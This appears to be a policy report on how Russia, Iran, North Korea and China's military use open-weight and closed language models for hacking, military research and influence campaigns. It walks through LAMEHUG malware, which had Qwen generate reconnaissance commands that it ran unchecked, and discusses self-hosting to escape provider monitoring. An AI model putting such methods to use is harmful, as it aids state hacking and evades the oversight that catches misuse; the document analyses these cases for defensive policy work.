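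| Test | T-pro 2.0 | Qwen3-32B | GigaChat 2 Max | YandexGPT5-Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian olympiad mathematics (T-Math) | 54.1 | 52.9 | 14.2 | 13.0 | 10.6 |
| General knowledge in Russian (ruMMLU-Pro) | 69.7 | 67.7 | 64.9 | 60.4 | 71.4 |
| Difficult requests in Russian (Arena Hard Ru) | 91.1 | 84.0 | 61.4 | 19.1 | 85.1 |

Almost all of T-pro's mathematical ability came from Alibaba, while T-Tech's own work mainly improved how the model handled requests in Russian. The two Russian commercial models scored low in mathematics, but OpenAI's GPT-4o scored even lower, so the results do not show that Russian developers were unusually weak. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 to reason step by step, and the older models lacked that training. Because Alibaba published the weights, Russian companies got this advance without paying to reproduce it.

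T-Tech describes YandexGPT-5-Lite, a small model from Russia's main search company, Yandex, as fully pre-trained. But Yandex also hosts Qwen and DeepSeek for its customers.

Much less is public about the other two countries. Researchers at the University of Tehran made PersianMind, an early Persian-language model, by adding Persian vocabulary to Meta's Llama 2 and training it further. One university project is weak evidence of what the Iranian state uses, but it shows that Iranian developers have also adapted an open-weight model, which is cheaper than training one from scratch.

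North Korea has no publicly known large language model. The security company Trend Micro says the country uses "advanced compute access" to automate cybercrime. If so, its hackers have better access to chips than its isolation suggests. They already use false identities to approach victims and could, for example, also use them to rent machines abroad.

### Why a state may need the weights more than a criminal does

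OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not offer their models in any of the three countries. A hacker can get around this with a false account and open another if it is banned. But it would be unwise for a ministry or an arms factory to give thousands of employees accounts that might all disappear on the same day, or for a general to rely on a command system that an American company could switch off during a war.

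States also have more to lose from a provider that reads their prompts. In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that the Iranian hacking group MuddyWater had asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and its encryption key. Google used this information to disrupt the wider campaign. If MuddyWater had hosted its own model, both would have stayed secret. An army that made a similar mistake might reveal where its units are.

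A state can spread the cost of adapting a model over many users. A fraudster has little reason to spend $17,000 adapting a model for one scam, but an intelligence service could use the adapted model in every department. It may also be able to train the model on intercepted calls and captured documents, which no commercial provider could supply.

These advantages depend on the task. In the worked example, the sanctioned state's best closed route was worth 50 points, and a large open model on its own machines was worth 62. If the state also has a domestic model with a C of 60, a p of 10% and a k of 10, that model is worth 44. The table compares three tasks, again with invented numbers.

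| Task | Closed model through resellers | Domestic model | Large open model | Gain from the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original example, where the closed model stops the state 30% of the time | 50 | 44 | 62 | 12 |
| Translating emails and researching targets, where it stops the state only 5% of the time | 72.5 | 44 | 62 | 0 |
| Analysing secret military data, which the state will not send abroad | Ruled out | 44 | 62 | 18 |

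Open-weight models may therefore help a state's army a good deal while adding nothing to its hackers' everyday work. A state with a better domestic model would gain less in the last row, which is one reason Russia may depend less on foreign weights than Iran or North Korea.

### State hackers who still use Gemini

American AI companies have repeatedly recorded state hackers from these countries using their models, which is the strongest evidence that the hackers can manage without open weights.

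Iran's APT42 is the clearest case. By November 2025 it had used Gemini to write phishing messages in the name of well-known think tanks and to research Israel's defences, and Google Threat Intelligence Group had disabled its accounts. In February 2026 Google reported that APT42 had given Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona likely to win a reply, and that it was also using Gemini to develop malware. Google again disabled the accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) says that Google's report that September still included APT42, which was using Gemini and other AI tools to look up email addresses and translate lures into local languages. APT42 has less need of its own model if it can keep regaining access to Gemini.

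North Korean groups have used Gemini for both theft and espionage:

- UNC1069, which steals cryptocurrency, researched where victims' wallet applications store their data and wrote excuses in Spanish for postponing meetings. It also tried to get code for stealing the currency.
- UNC4899 researched software flaws and developed code, probably to attack web browsers and devices at the edge of a network, such as routers.
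- UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, looked up job roles and salaries at defence and cybersecurity companies.

APT45, another North Korean group, worked on a larger scale. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT45 had sent an AI model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws one after another and check whether attack code for them worked. Google says managing so many attack programs would be impractical without AI. It does not name the model, but its ability to see the prompts suggests Gemini.

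The evidence on Russia is less specific. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had disrupted a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations (Otto, 2026, *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*). Google Threat Intelligence Group also found two pieces of malware, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian hackers had used against Ukrainian organisations. An AI model had padded both with harmless code to disguise what they did. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Almost any model, open or closed, could have written this padding.

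Most of these tasks resemble ordinary office work, so safeguards rarely block them, and switching to a weaker private model would bring little benefit. Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no state group gain a breakthrough capability from AI as of February 2026. But APT42 and UNC1069 could be using open models for their more sensitive work, and Google would not see that use.

Gizmodo reported that Google found UNC6508, a Chinese state group, running an open model inside its victims' cloud systems, which left less of a trail than a commercial model would have. Russian, Iranian and North Korean hackers could do the same without using any chips of their own.

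The pressure to do so may grow as hackers use agents for more of their work. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to systems of several autonomous agents. These systems send far more requests than a person does, which raises the bill and gives the provider more activity to detect.

A Russian or Iranian hacker could also use a commercial service in China for routine work, without any hardware of their own. DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to their own models, and members of criminal forums consider DeepSeek's safeguards lighter than American ones. However, a Chinese company would hold the record. That may not worry a thief, but Russian intelligence officers would probably rather not share their targets with China. Google and Anthropic cannot see activity on these services, so it is unknown how much state groups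 use them.

### LAMEHUG and the Qwen model it called

The best-documented use of an open-weight model by hackers from any of the three countries did not involve self-hosting. CERT-UA, Ukraine's national team for responding to cyberattacks, described the case in July 2025 in *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software*. The hackers had used a hacked account to email government bodies while posing as a ministry representative. The attachment contained a program that CERT-UA named LAMEHUG and Google calls PROMPTSTEAL.

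LAMEHUG used a language model to write its commands while it was running on the victim's computer. CERT-UA's original alert, which the AI Incident Database carries in translation, identifies the model as Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The attack worked in four steps:

1. The program pretended to generate images, which kept the victim occupied.
2. In the background, it sent fixed requests to Qwen through Hugging Face's API. One asked for commands to collect details of the computer and its network, and another for commands to copy office documents, PDFs and text files into one folder.
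3. It ran whatever commands came back, without checking them.
4. It sent the results to a server that the attackers controlled.

CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russia's special services. Google Threat Intelligence Group also attributed it to APT28, without qualifying its confidence, and said this was the first time it had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

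The attackers gained little from Qwen's abilities. A competent programmer could have written the same commands in a few minutes and put them in the malware. Having the malware request them from a model may help it avoid antivirus software, which looks for familiar code, because the commands are not in the file and can vary between runs. But the method can fail if the model returns a faulty command. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* notes that Google did not confirm that the method works reliably.

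LAMEHUG's makers did not gain much privacy either, because Hugging Face could see and stop the malware's requests even though Alibaba could not. Google believes the malware used stolen API tokens, which Hugging Face could cancel. A company under attack could also block its computers from contacting the site. In these respects LAMEHUG is no safer for its makers than HONESTCUE, malware that depends on Gemini.

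APT28 could easily have hosted the model itself, because a compressed copy fits on a single graphics card. It probably used Hugging Face because it was easier to set up and traffic to a well-known site attracts less suspicion than traffic to an unknown server. Even a well-resourced state group may therefore choose convenience over secrecy when the task is simple. Although LAMEHUG is good evidence that Russian hackers use open models, it only weakly suggests that they need them.

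### Documented and inferred gains

The evidence is much better for some uses than others, as the following table shows.

| Use | What sources document | Gain from open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian industry | Heavy use of Chinese open models in Russia | Documented for Russia, inferred for the others |
| Hacking | Frequent use of Gemini by Iranian and North Korean groups, and Russia's use of Qwen in LAMEHUG | Small in LAMEHUG, otherwise inferred |
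| Surveillance | An Iranian attempt to build a tool with Gemini | Inferred |
| Weapons and command systems | General statements that Russia uses AI in warfare | Inferred |

Russian companies have adopted open models quickly. Customers of Yandex AI Studio, a Russian cloud platform, used 597 billion tokens in the first half of 2026, 18 times as many as a year earlier, according to data from the newspaper Kommersant summarised in Sputnik's *媒体：俄罗斯企业加大对中国大语言模型的使用* (2026). Yandex's own models accounted for 54%, Qwen for 21.2%, DeepSeek for 13.5% and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS for 7.5%. The three foreign families therefore supplied about 250 billion tokens, including about 45 billion from GPT-OSS, even though OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia.

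A second platform, MTS Web Services, reported 400 billion tokens from Chinese models over the same six months, 11 times its total for 2025. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) gives figures for Qwen, GLM and Kimi that add up to 434 billion, so the breakdown and the total may cover different periods. The newspaper attributes the growth to lower cost and the ability to run the models inside Russia. Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026) cites a report from the Valdai Club, a Russian policy forum, that also attributes it to the country's long-standing shortage of computing power. Sputnik is Russian state media, but its account here agrees with the cloud companies' figures.

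These figures measure use, which overstates the gain because most of these customers could have used a Yandex or Sber model instead. A bank that summarises contracts with Qwen is also not an attacker. But civilian use gives a country servers, engineers and adapted models that its government can also use. This may be particularly easy in Russia, where a new law puts domestic models under state control, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* (2026). The law could also lead the army to use Russian models instead of Chinese ones.

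APT42 is again the most revealing case for surveillance. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that in 2025 APT42 used Gemini to develop and test a tool that turned plain-language questions into database searches. The tool could find the owner of a phone number, trace a person's travel or list people who had something in common. APT42 showed Gemini the structure of its databases of personal information, and Google then disabled APT42's accounts. A small open model can write such searches, and the data would never leave Iran. APT42 could therefore have rebuilt the tool after the ban, but nobody has shown that it did.

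Open weights should matter most in military use, but the evidence there is the poorest. Trend Micro says Russia applies AI to warfare and surveillance despite its limited hardware. Its fuller report, *Nation-Aligned APTs in 2025*, describes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an informal bloc that uses AI to get around Western sanctions. These are broad judgements from a company that sells security products. Much military AI also doesn't involve language models. A drone that recognises vehicles, for example, can use a small specialised model that a sanctioned state could train itself.

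There is no direct evidence that the Russian or Iranian armed forces used a particular open-weight language model in 2026, whereas Chinese military researchers have named theirs in published papers. An army would run such a model on a closed network, where no outside company could see it, so the lack of evidence is only a weak sign that they didn't use one. Russian companies use Qwen and DeepSeek widely, so someone in the Russian military probably does too, at least for translation, paperwork and sorting intercepted messages. It is much harder to guess whether any of the three countries has put an open model into a weapon or a command system.

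Russia probably gains more in total than Iran or North Korea, because it has the servers and engineers to use open models across a large economy and army. Iran and North Korea may gain more relative to their alternatives, since neither has a known domestic model close to Sber's GigaChat. All three can keep the models they have already downloaded, but they depend on foreign companies for new ones. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, Russia could continue with GigaChat and gradually fall further behind, while Iran and North Korea would have to rely on ageing weights or whatever access to closed models their hackers could obtain.

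## Chinese military research built on Llama and its successors

More is publicly known about the language models China's armed forces use than about those used by the armed forces of Russia, Iran or North Korea. Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA) publish papers and file patents, and its purchasing offices post requests online. Documents from 2024 often name Meta's Llama, while later ones mostly name Chinese models.

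### ChatBIT

The best-known case is ChatBIT, a chatbot that six researchers described in a Chinese defence journal in June 2024 (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*). They wanted a model that could answer questions about military intelligence gathered from public material, and considered existing models too prone to making things up. Two of the six worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the others at civilian universities.

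The team collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and used them to fine-tune LLaMA-13B. It then compared the resulting model, ChatBIT, with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot based on Llama, on questions about military subjects. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference answer, without checking whether the answer is true. A model can gain a few points by picking up the style of the reference answers, so the scores are weak evidence of whether ChatBIT made fewer things up.

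*PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes two examples that the researchers chose for their paper. In one, ChatBIT correctly explained what the US Army Research Laboratory does, while Vicuna got it wrong. In the other, ChatBIT gave a fuller explanation of a way to measure what a weapon contributes in combat.

The case became widely known through a Reuters report, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published as *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (2024). The report said ChatBIT had outperformed models that were roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4. The 90% figure is a claim about Vicuna's general ability, so it does not show that ChatBIT came near GPT-4.

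Reuters also said the team had used Llama 2, but the paper's abstract says LLaMA-13B, which is how Meta wrote the name of its first Llama. That model became public through a leak, while Meta published Llama 2 itself, so ChatBIT may have started from a leaked copy instead of an open release.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called the 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison shows how small the project was, though it is a little unfair because fine-tuning always uses far less data than the original training. If each record averaged 500 tokens, fine-tuning on all of them three times would cost about $26, assuming $2 per chip-hour and chips running at 25% of peak speed.

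Even training the base model, which Cheung says used one trillion tokens, would cost only about $175,000 at the same rates. The cost in 2023 would have been higher, because chips were slower and the team would also have needed data and engineers, but a major military could have paid it many times over. Llama saved the researchers time and effort and probably made the project possible for a small academic team, but China could have made such a model itself.

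Reuters found no evidence that the PLA had put ChatBIT into service. The paper describes strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions as uses to explore in the future.

### Meta's response and its licence

Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was unauthorised. Its terms prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. The company also said the role of one outdated American model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

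Meta was right that the model was old. If ChatBIT used the first Llama, its base model was more than a year old when the paper came out. This is a reason to doubt the usefulness of ChatBIT, but not of systems built on later versions of Llama, which the researchers could download just as easily.

Meta's licence terms made no difference to the PLA, because Meta could neither sue it nor cut off its access for breaking them. Cheung calls such restrictions "paper tigers". They do affect American companies and agencies, which have to obey them. Three days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that it would let US national security agencies and their contractors use Llama.

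### Other projects that used Llama

ChatBIT is one of several Chinese projects that used or studied Llama for military or police work. Cheung found that researchers at AVIC, China's state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to plan how a fighter could jam enemy radar. Llama chose the general settings, and a second system that learns by trial and error made the fast adjustments. In a simulation, the combination improved scores by roughly 25% to 31%. Researchers at the state arms maker NORINCO explored using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to control simulated troops in training exercises. Chinese police experts studied Llama for sorting reports and predicting crime.

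*Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report from the security company Recorded Future, describes more examples from patents. One is an October 2024 application from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology for a system that processes satellite images with small Llama models. But patents are unreliable evidence of which models anyone ran. One application from the Academy of Military Science lists Llama alongside Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, three models whose weights Google DeepMind never published. Haver also warns that people who develop or sell these tools have a reason to exaggerate how well the tools work.

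Chinese alternatives were already available by then. Geng Guotong, one of the ChatBIT researchers, was also behind a December 2024 patent application for a tool that turns English-language websites into Chinese news briefs. The application mentions Llama as well as ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and a model from the Chinese company Baichuan. Two months earlier, a NORINCO institute had applied to patent a model for every stage of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation. The model was based on ChatGLM, which Tsinghua University developed with Zhipu, the company now called Z.AI. If Meta had never released Llama, these teams would probably have used one of the Chinese models, perhaps with somewhat worse results.

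### The move to Chinese models

DeepSeek's success in early 2025 made the choice easier. By March the PLA had begun using DeepSeek's models in various non-combat roles and was studying whether they could help in combat, according to FDD's *China's Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), which summarises a newspaper report. In October Reuters reported that a dozen PLA tenders from that year indicated use of DeepSeek, while one mentioned Qwen (The Jerusalem Post carried the article).

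The PLA had political as well as technical reasons to switch. Its researchers say DeepSeek runs well on Huawei's chips, which reduces dependence on American hardware. Haver also cites researchers at China's police university who worried that ChatGPT could bring "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. They might object to an American open model for the same reason, even if it ran entirely on Chinese machines.

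The table lists some of the requests that have since become public. McFaul and Bresnick of CSET found several of them among thousands of PLA procurement documents and published them in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (April 2026). The others come from a US congressional investigation summarised in IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026).

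| Date | Models named | What the military wanted | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model for an office network that staff could adapt | IANS |
| March 2025 | DeepSeek and others | A training range for hackers, with "intelligent attack" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | McFaul and Bresnick |
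| August 2025 | DeepSeek | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software development and AI agents on a network with no internet access | IANS |
| July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |

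Open weights suit an army because a model hosted elsewhere by a company could not work on a network like the one in the May 2026 request.

These documents describe what a unit wanted to buy, and some of the systems may never have been built. The congressional investigators did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. They also cite a July 2026 hacking-range notice that uses the same two phrases as the March 2025 one, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so some projects may appear in the record twice.

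The number of requests is also small. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, found dozens of documents naming DeepSeek over six months on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. Most of those notices presumably have nothing to do with AI, and secret projects would not appear there. The documents are therefore better evidence of which models the PLA prefers than of how much it uses them.

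Some of the performance claims are hard to believe. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. At that rate, the system spent less than five milliseconds on each scenario, so DeepSeek probably did not reason through each one. The human planners would spend only about 17 seconds on each. Reuters could not verify the claim.

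Cheung and Lau report that researchers at a PLA artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small drones. They also found that its V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Chinese police have also adopted DeepSeek, mostly for drafting documents and other basic tasks.

Much of this evidence depends on one analyst, Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank. Cheung wrote the foundation's article on ChatBIT, co-wrote the one on DeepSeek and supplied material for the Reuters reports of 2025 and 2026. But CSET, Recorded Future and the congressional investigators also found the PLA turning to Chinese models, so the evidence for the overall trend does not come from Cheung alone.

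"DeepSeek-70B" in the May 2025 request probably refers to the 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which DeepSeek made by further training one of Meta's Llama models. A unit that asked for a Chinese model may therefore have received one built on American weights.

### What another American release would add

An American open-weight model adds little to what the PLA can do if a Chinese one is already better. In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was ahead of Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. The report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China concludes that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance customers want.

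Chinese models also lead in hacking, where an army might have the most to gain. According to the same report, a US government institute found Z.AI's model to be the most capable open-weight model yet released for cyber operations. An American developer reported in September that the model could build complete exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

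A model can be useful without being the best overall. Russian cloud customers used OpenAI's GPT-OSS even though Qwen and DeepSeek were available on the same platform. An American model might be unusually good at English, or small enough to run on a drone. The Decoder reports that the PLA is also testing AI for ship tracking and target acquisition, tasks that may not need a language model.

The PLA may not need published weights, even Chinese ones, because it can contract with Chinese companies directly. A US State Department spokesperson said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The congressional investigators reported that people associated with a PLA cyber unit had visited Z.AI's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The investigators had only moderate confidence that the visits indicated a channel between the two,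 and did not say what the visitors discussed. Russia, Iran and North Korea have no such influence over Chinese developers, so they depend more on what those companies choose to publish.

The PLA would gain much more if an American company published the weights of its best closed model. Chinese open models still trailed the closed frontier by about three months on general tests in December. The benefit would be temporary if Chinese developers soon reached the same level anyway, but a few months could matter in a crisis. The PLA could also keep using the model indefinitely.

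### Whether American models helped China catch up

Someone could accept all of this and still blame earlier American releases. They could argue that Llama adds little to the PLA today only because Chinese developers learned from it and then built the models the PLA now uses.

Some evidence supports this. Chinese researchers practised on Llama when it was among the best models they could modify, and DeepSeek used it for some of the smaller versions of R1. But the new reasoning ability in those versions came from DeepSeek, which trained it into Meta's model. The example shows that Llama was convenient, but it is weak evidence that DeepSeek learned how to build R1 from Llama.

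The House report focuses more on closed models, saying that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities distilled from American models. Moonshot has denied that it built Kimi K3 this way. American chips also contributed, since DeepSeek and other Chinese companies trained many of their models on them. William Hannas, an analyst at CSET, told Reuters in 2024 that Chinese and American AI scientists worked together too much for China to be excluded from new developments. Nobody has determined how much of China's progress came from American open weights rather than these other sources.

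Chinese military researchers have also trained models on the outputs of closed models. In July 2026 Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that PLA researchers widely used this technique, called distillation, in some cases with OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026)). Researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which works on intelligence and cyberwarfare, had GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then trained a domestic model on the summaries. They would not have trusted an outside company's model with classified information, but the domestic model could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Claude 3 Haiku to write training data for a model that monitors social media, although Anthropic does not sell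 access to Claude in China.

Keeping weights private therefore does not stop the PLA from learning from a company's models, but the company can make this harder by banning accounts and hiding the models' full reasoning. With the weights, a Chinese developer could generate as many answers as its chips allowed, see all of the reasoning and train the model further.

The argument about catching up is therefore strongest for a model that is ahead of any Chinese model. Chinese developers have the chips and engineers to learn from such a model, and could pass what they learn to the PLA through their next release. They have much less to learn from an American open model that trails their own.

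## Open and closed models in influence operations

People who run covert influence campaigns, which try to sway public opinion while hiding who is behind them, rarely name the models they use, unlike Chinese military researchers, who do so in papers and patents. Investigators have still linked several campaigns to particular models, and these cases suggest that propagandists need less from a model than most other attackers.

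### What a campaign needs from a model

A campaign can use AI to write large amounts of text, translate it, invent people, make images and imitate voices. Much of this work only has to be passable. CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, set up more than 300 websites between January and September 2025, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). Most pose as local news outlets, and the network fills them with articles from real outlets, rewritten by a language model. This filler makes a site look established by the time the network uses it to publish a forged document or a fake interview. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, 29 had so far published only filler.

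A small model can easily produce that much text. If 300 sites each published ten 700-token articles a day, they would need 2.1 million tokens daily. A home computer generating 50 tokens a second could produce them in less than 12 hours. A closed model at an illustrative $45 per million tokens would cost about $95 a day, or $34,500 a year. A state can afford either. OpenAI found that a ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had drawn up plans for campaigns in Africa with budgets of up to $600,000 a year.

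Other tasks are harder. An article has to be better to get past a real editor than to fill a fake newspaper. CopyCop has also begun publishing in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili, and small models tend to be weaker in languages that made up little of their training text. Imitating a particular journalist's voice requires a separate audio model.

### How closed models come to light

A company that runs a closed model can compare what an account generated with what later appeared online. OpenAI did this with Rybar and found that X and Telegram accounts with no declared connection to the network had posted exact copies of comments ChatGPT wrote. These matches are strong evidence of which model wrote the comments and which campaign posted them.

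The two campaigns OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 also came to light through ChatGPT accounts. The Russian one, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Its operators appear to have secretly controlled a supposed think tank, the Social Research Center. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the center's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and that they produced much of its research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings.

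The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign content, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The reports exposed the operators and, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), revealed details of campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia.

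The Iranian campaign invented at least seven journalists, who offered editors articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write the pitches and produce batches of social media comments.

One company's records can also show that someone used another company's model. A Russian user wrote articles about African politics under the name Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not seem to exist. The user asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini, and for changes to a picture that Gemini appeared to have made.

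### How open models come to light

With a self-hosted model, investigators have to work from the operator's mistakes. Recorded Future had four main clues about CopyCop:

- Some articles still contained the model's replies to its instructions. One mentioned that its knowledge ended in January 2023.
- A web address tied to John Mark Dougan, an American in Moscow who very likely runs the sites, showed the login page of Open WebUI, a program for chatting with self-hosted models.
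- Dougan gave a French television interview in which the screen showed a script that restarted Ollama, a program for running models locally.
- At a public discussion in Moscow, Dougan mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama and described asking the state news agency TASS for articles to train models on.

Together these clues make it very likely that CopyCop hosts its own model, but they are weaker evidence of which one. Recorded Future names two uncensored models based on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, partly because they were the most popular of their kind. It also sometimes refers to Llama 3 and sometimes to Llama 3.1, and it notes that models can misstate their own knowledge cutoff. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury say that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, helped pay for Dougan's servers.

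The evidence is weaker for Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign that sends false stories to journalists and fact-checkers to waste their time. WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* (2025) reports that researchers ran the campaign's pictures through SightEngine, a program that estimates which AI model made an image. SightEngine gave a 99% likelihood that several pictures of Muslim migrants supposedly rioting in Berlin and Paris came from Flux, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. The company publishes the weights of some versions of Flux and sells access to others, and SightEngine's result doesn't show whether the operators ran the model themselves or used it through an online service. Google Threat Intelligence Group also suspects that the operators cloned real journalists' voices, but it does not name the tool.

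GoLaxy, a Beijing company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, became known through a leak of 399 pages, apparently by an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. Brett Goldstein, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, told The Register that some of the leaked documents mention using DeepSeek, according to Thomson. It is unclear from this whether GoLaxy ran the model itself or paid DeepSeek for access. The documents list Chinese military and government bodies as clients, including the PLA unit responsible for psychological operations against Taiwan, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). GoLaxy denied building a bot network. After the *New York Times* contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website, according to a copy of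 the newspaper's article in the AI Incident Database.

The case of the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement may have involved both closed and open models. The user's status reports claimed that teams in one province had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own machines, but OpenAI could not confirm this.

### The documented cases side by side

OpenAI rates campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A category 1 campaign stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own accounts. A category 3 campaign has reached several communities on several platforms, and a category 4 campaign has reached mainstream media. The table includes two more campaigns that used ChatGPT. In one, Chinese accounts tried to stir up anger about American data centres. In the other, Russian accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an expert community based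 in Israel.

| Operator | Model | Open or closed | How investigators identified it | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyCop (Russia) | Probably an uncensored Llama 3 | Open, self-hosted | Errors in articles, a login page, a script on television, the operator's remarks | High for its main stories, little or none for AI filler in 2024 |
| Operation Overload (pro-Russian) | Flux for some images, unknown voice tool | Unclear | Image classifier, suspiciously close voice match | Some viral posts |
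| GoLaxy (China) | DeepSeek | Open model, host unknown | Leaked documents | Unknown |
| Chinese law enforcement | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, by its own account | Open, with ChatGPT for reports | Reports pasted into ChatGPT | Very low for most posts |
| Data centre campaign (China) | ChatGPT | Closed | Account records | Category 1 |
| Burke Institute (Russia) | ChatGPT | Closed | Account records | Low category 3 |
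| Rybar (Russia) | ChatGPT | Closed | Account records matched to posts | High category 3 |
| "Manuel Godsin" (Russia) | ChatGPT and Gemini | Closed | Account records, after a tip from Meta | Low category 4 |
| Fake journalists (Iran) | ChatGPT | Closed | Account records | Category 4 |
| Dark Clark (Russia) | ChatGPT | Closed | Account records | Category 5 |

Six of the ten campaigns used closed models, and three used, or said they used, open ones. All six closed cases come from OpenAI's records, while every open case came to light through a leak or an operator's mistake. A careful operator with a self-hosted model would therefore not appear in the table.

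If investigators are twice as likely to identify a closed model as an open one, the table's counts imply that equal numbers of influence campaigns use each kind. If they are five times as likely, about 70% of campaigns use open models. A factor in that range seems reasonable, but it is a guess. The ten cases are also a selection, since OpenAI has exposed campaigns that the table omits. If 30 known campaigns used closed models and only three used open ones, investigators would have to be ten times as likely to identify a closed model for the real numbers to be equal. The table supports the claim that influence operators use both kinds of model, but it provides little evidence about the proportions.

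The "closed" label can also be misleading within a single campaign, because OpenAI sees only the work done in ChatGPT. Most of Dark Clark's published material came from elsewhere. OpenAI also found AI-generated cartoons from the Chinese campaign against Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi that did not appear to come from its models.

### What AI has done for reach

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that it had not seen AI give influence campaigns a breakthrough capability. Operators from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia used Gemini mostly for research, writing and adapting text for other countries. They had become better at building their own tools and used AI-generated narration more often. However, Google had not found the text and images they made with Gemini in circulation, so it could not measure how audiences reacted.

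OpenAI similarly said in 2024 that five campaigns had not meaningfully increased their audience by using its models (Silicon Republic). Josh Goldstein of CSET warned at the time against reading too much into that report (GZERO Media, *Generative influence*). His warning was sensible, because although OpenAI rated most of the campaigns it found 1 or 2, it gave the Iranian one a 4 and Dark Clark a 5, making Dark Clark the first category 5 campaign it had disrupted (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*).

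AI probably explains little of that success. Dark Clark had a staffed organisation that looked independent. Editors at about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published almost 100 of the Iranian campaign's articles. ChatGPT wrote that campaign's social media comments in batches, and they drew few likes or replies. OpenAI said both campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before the AI age, though AI made some of the work easier.

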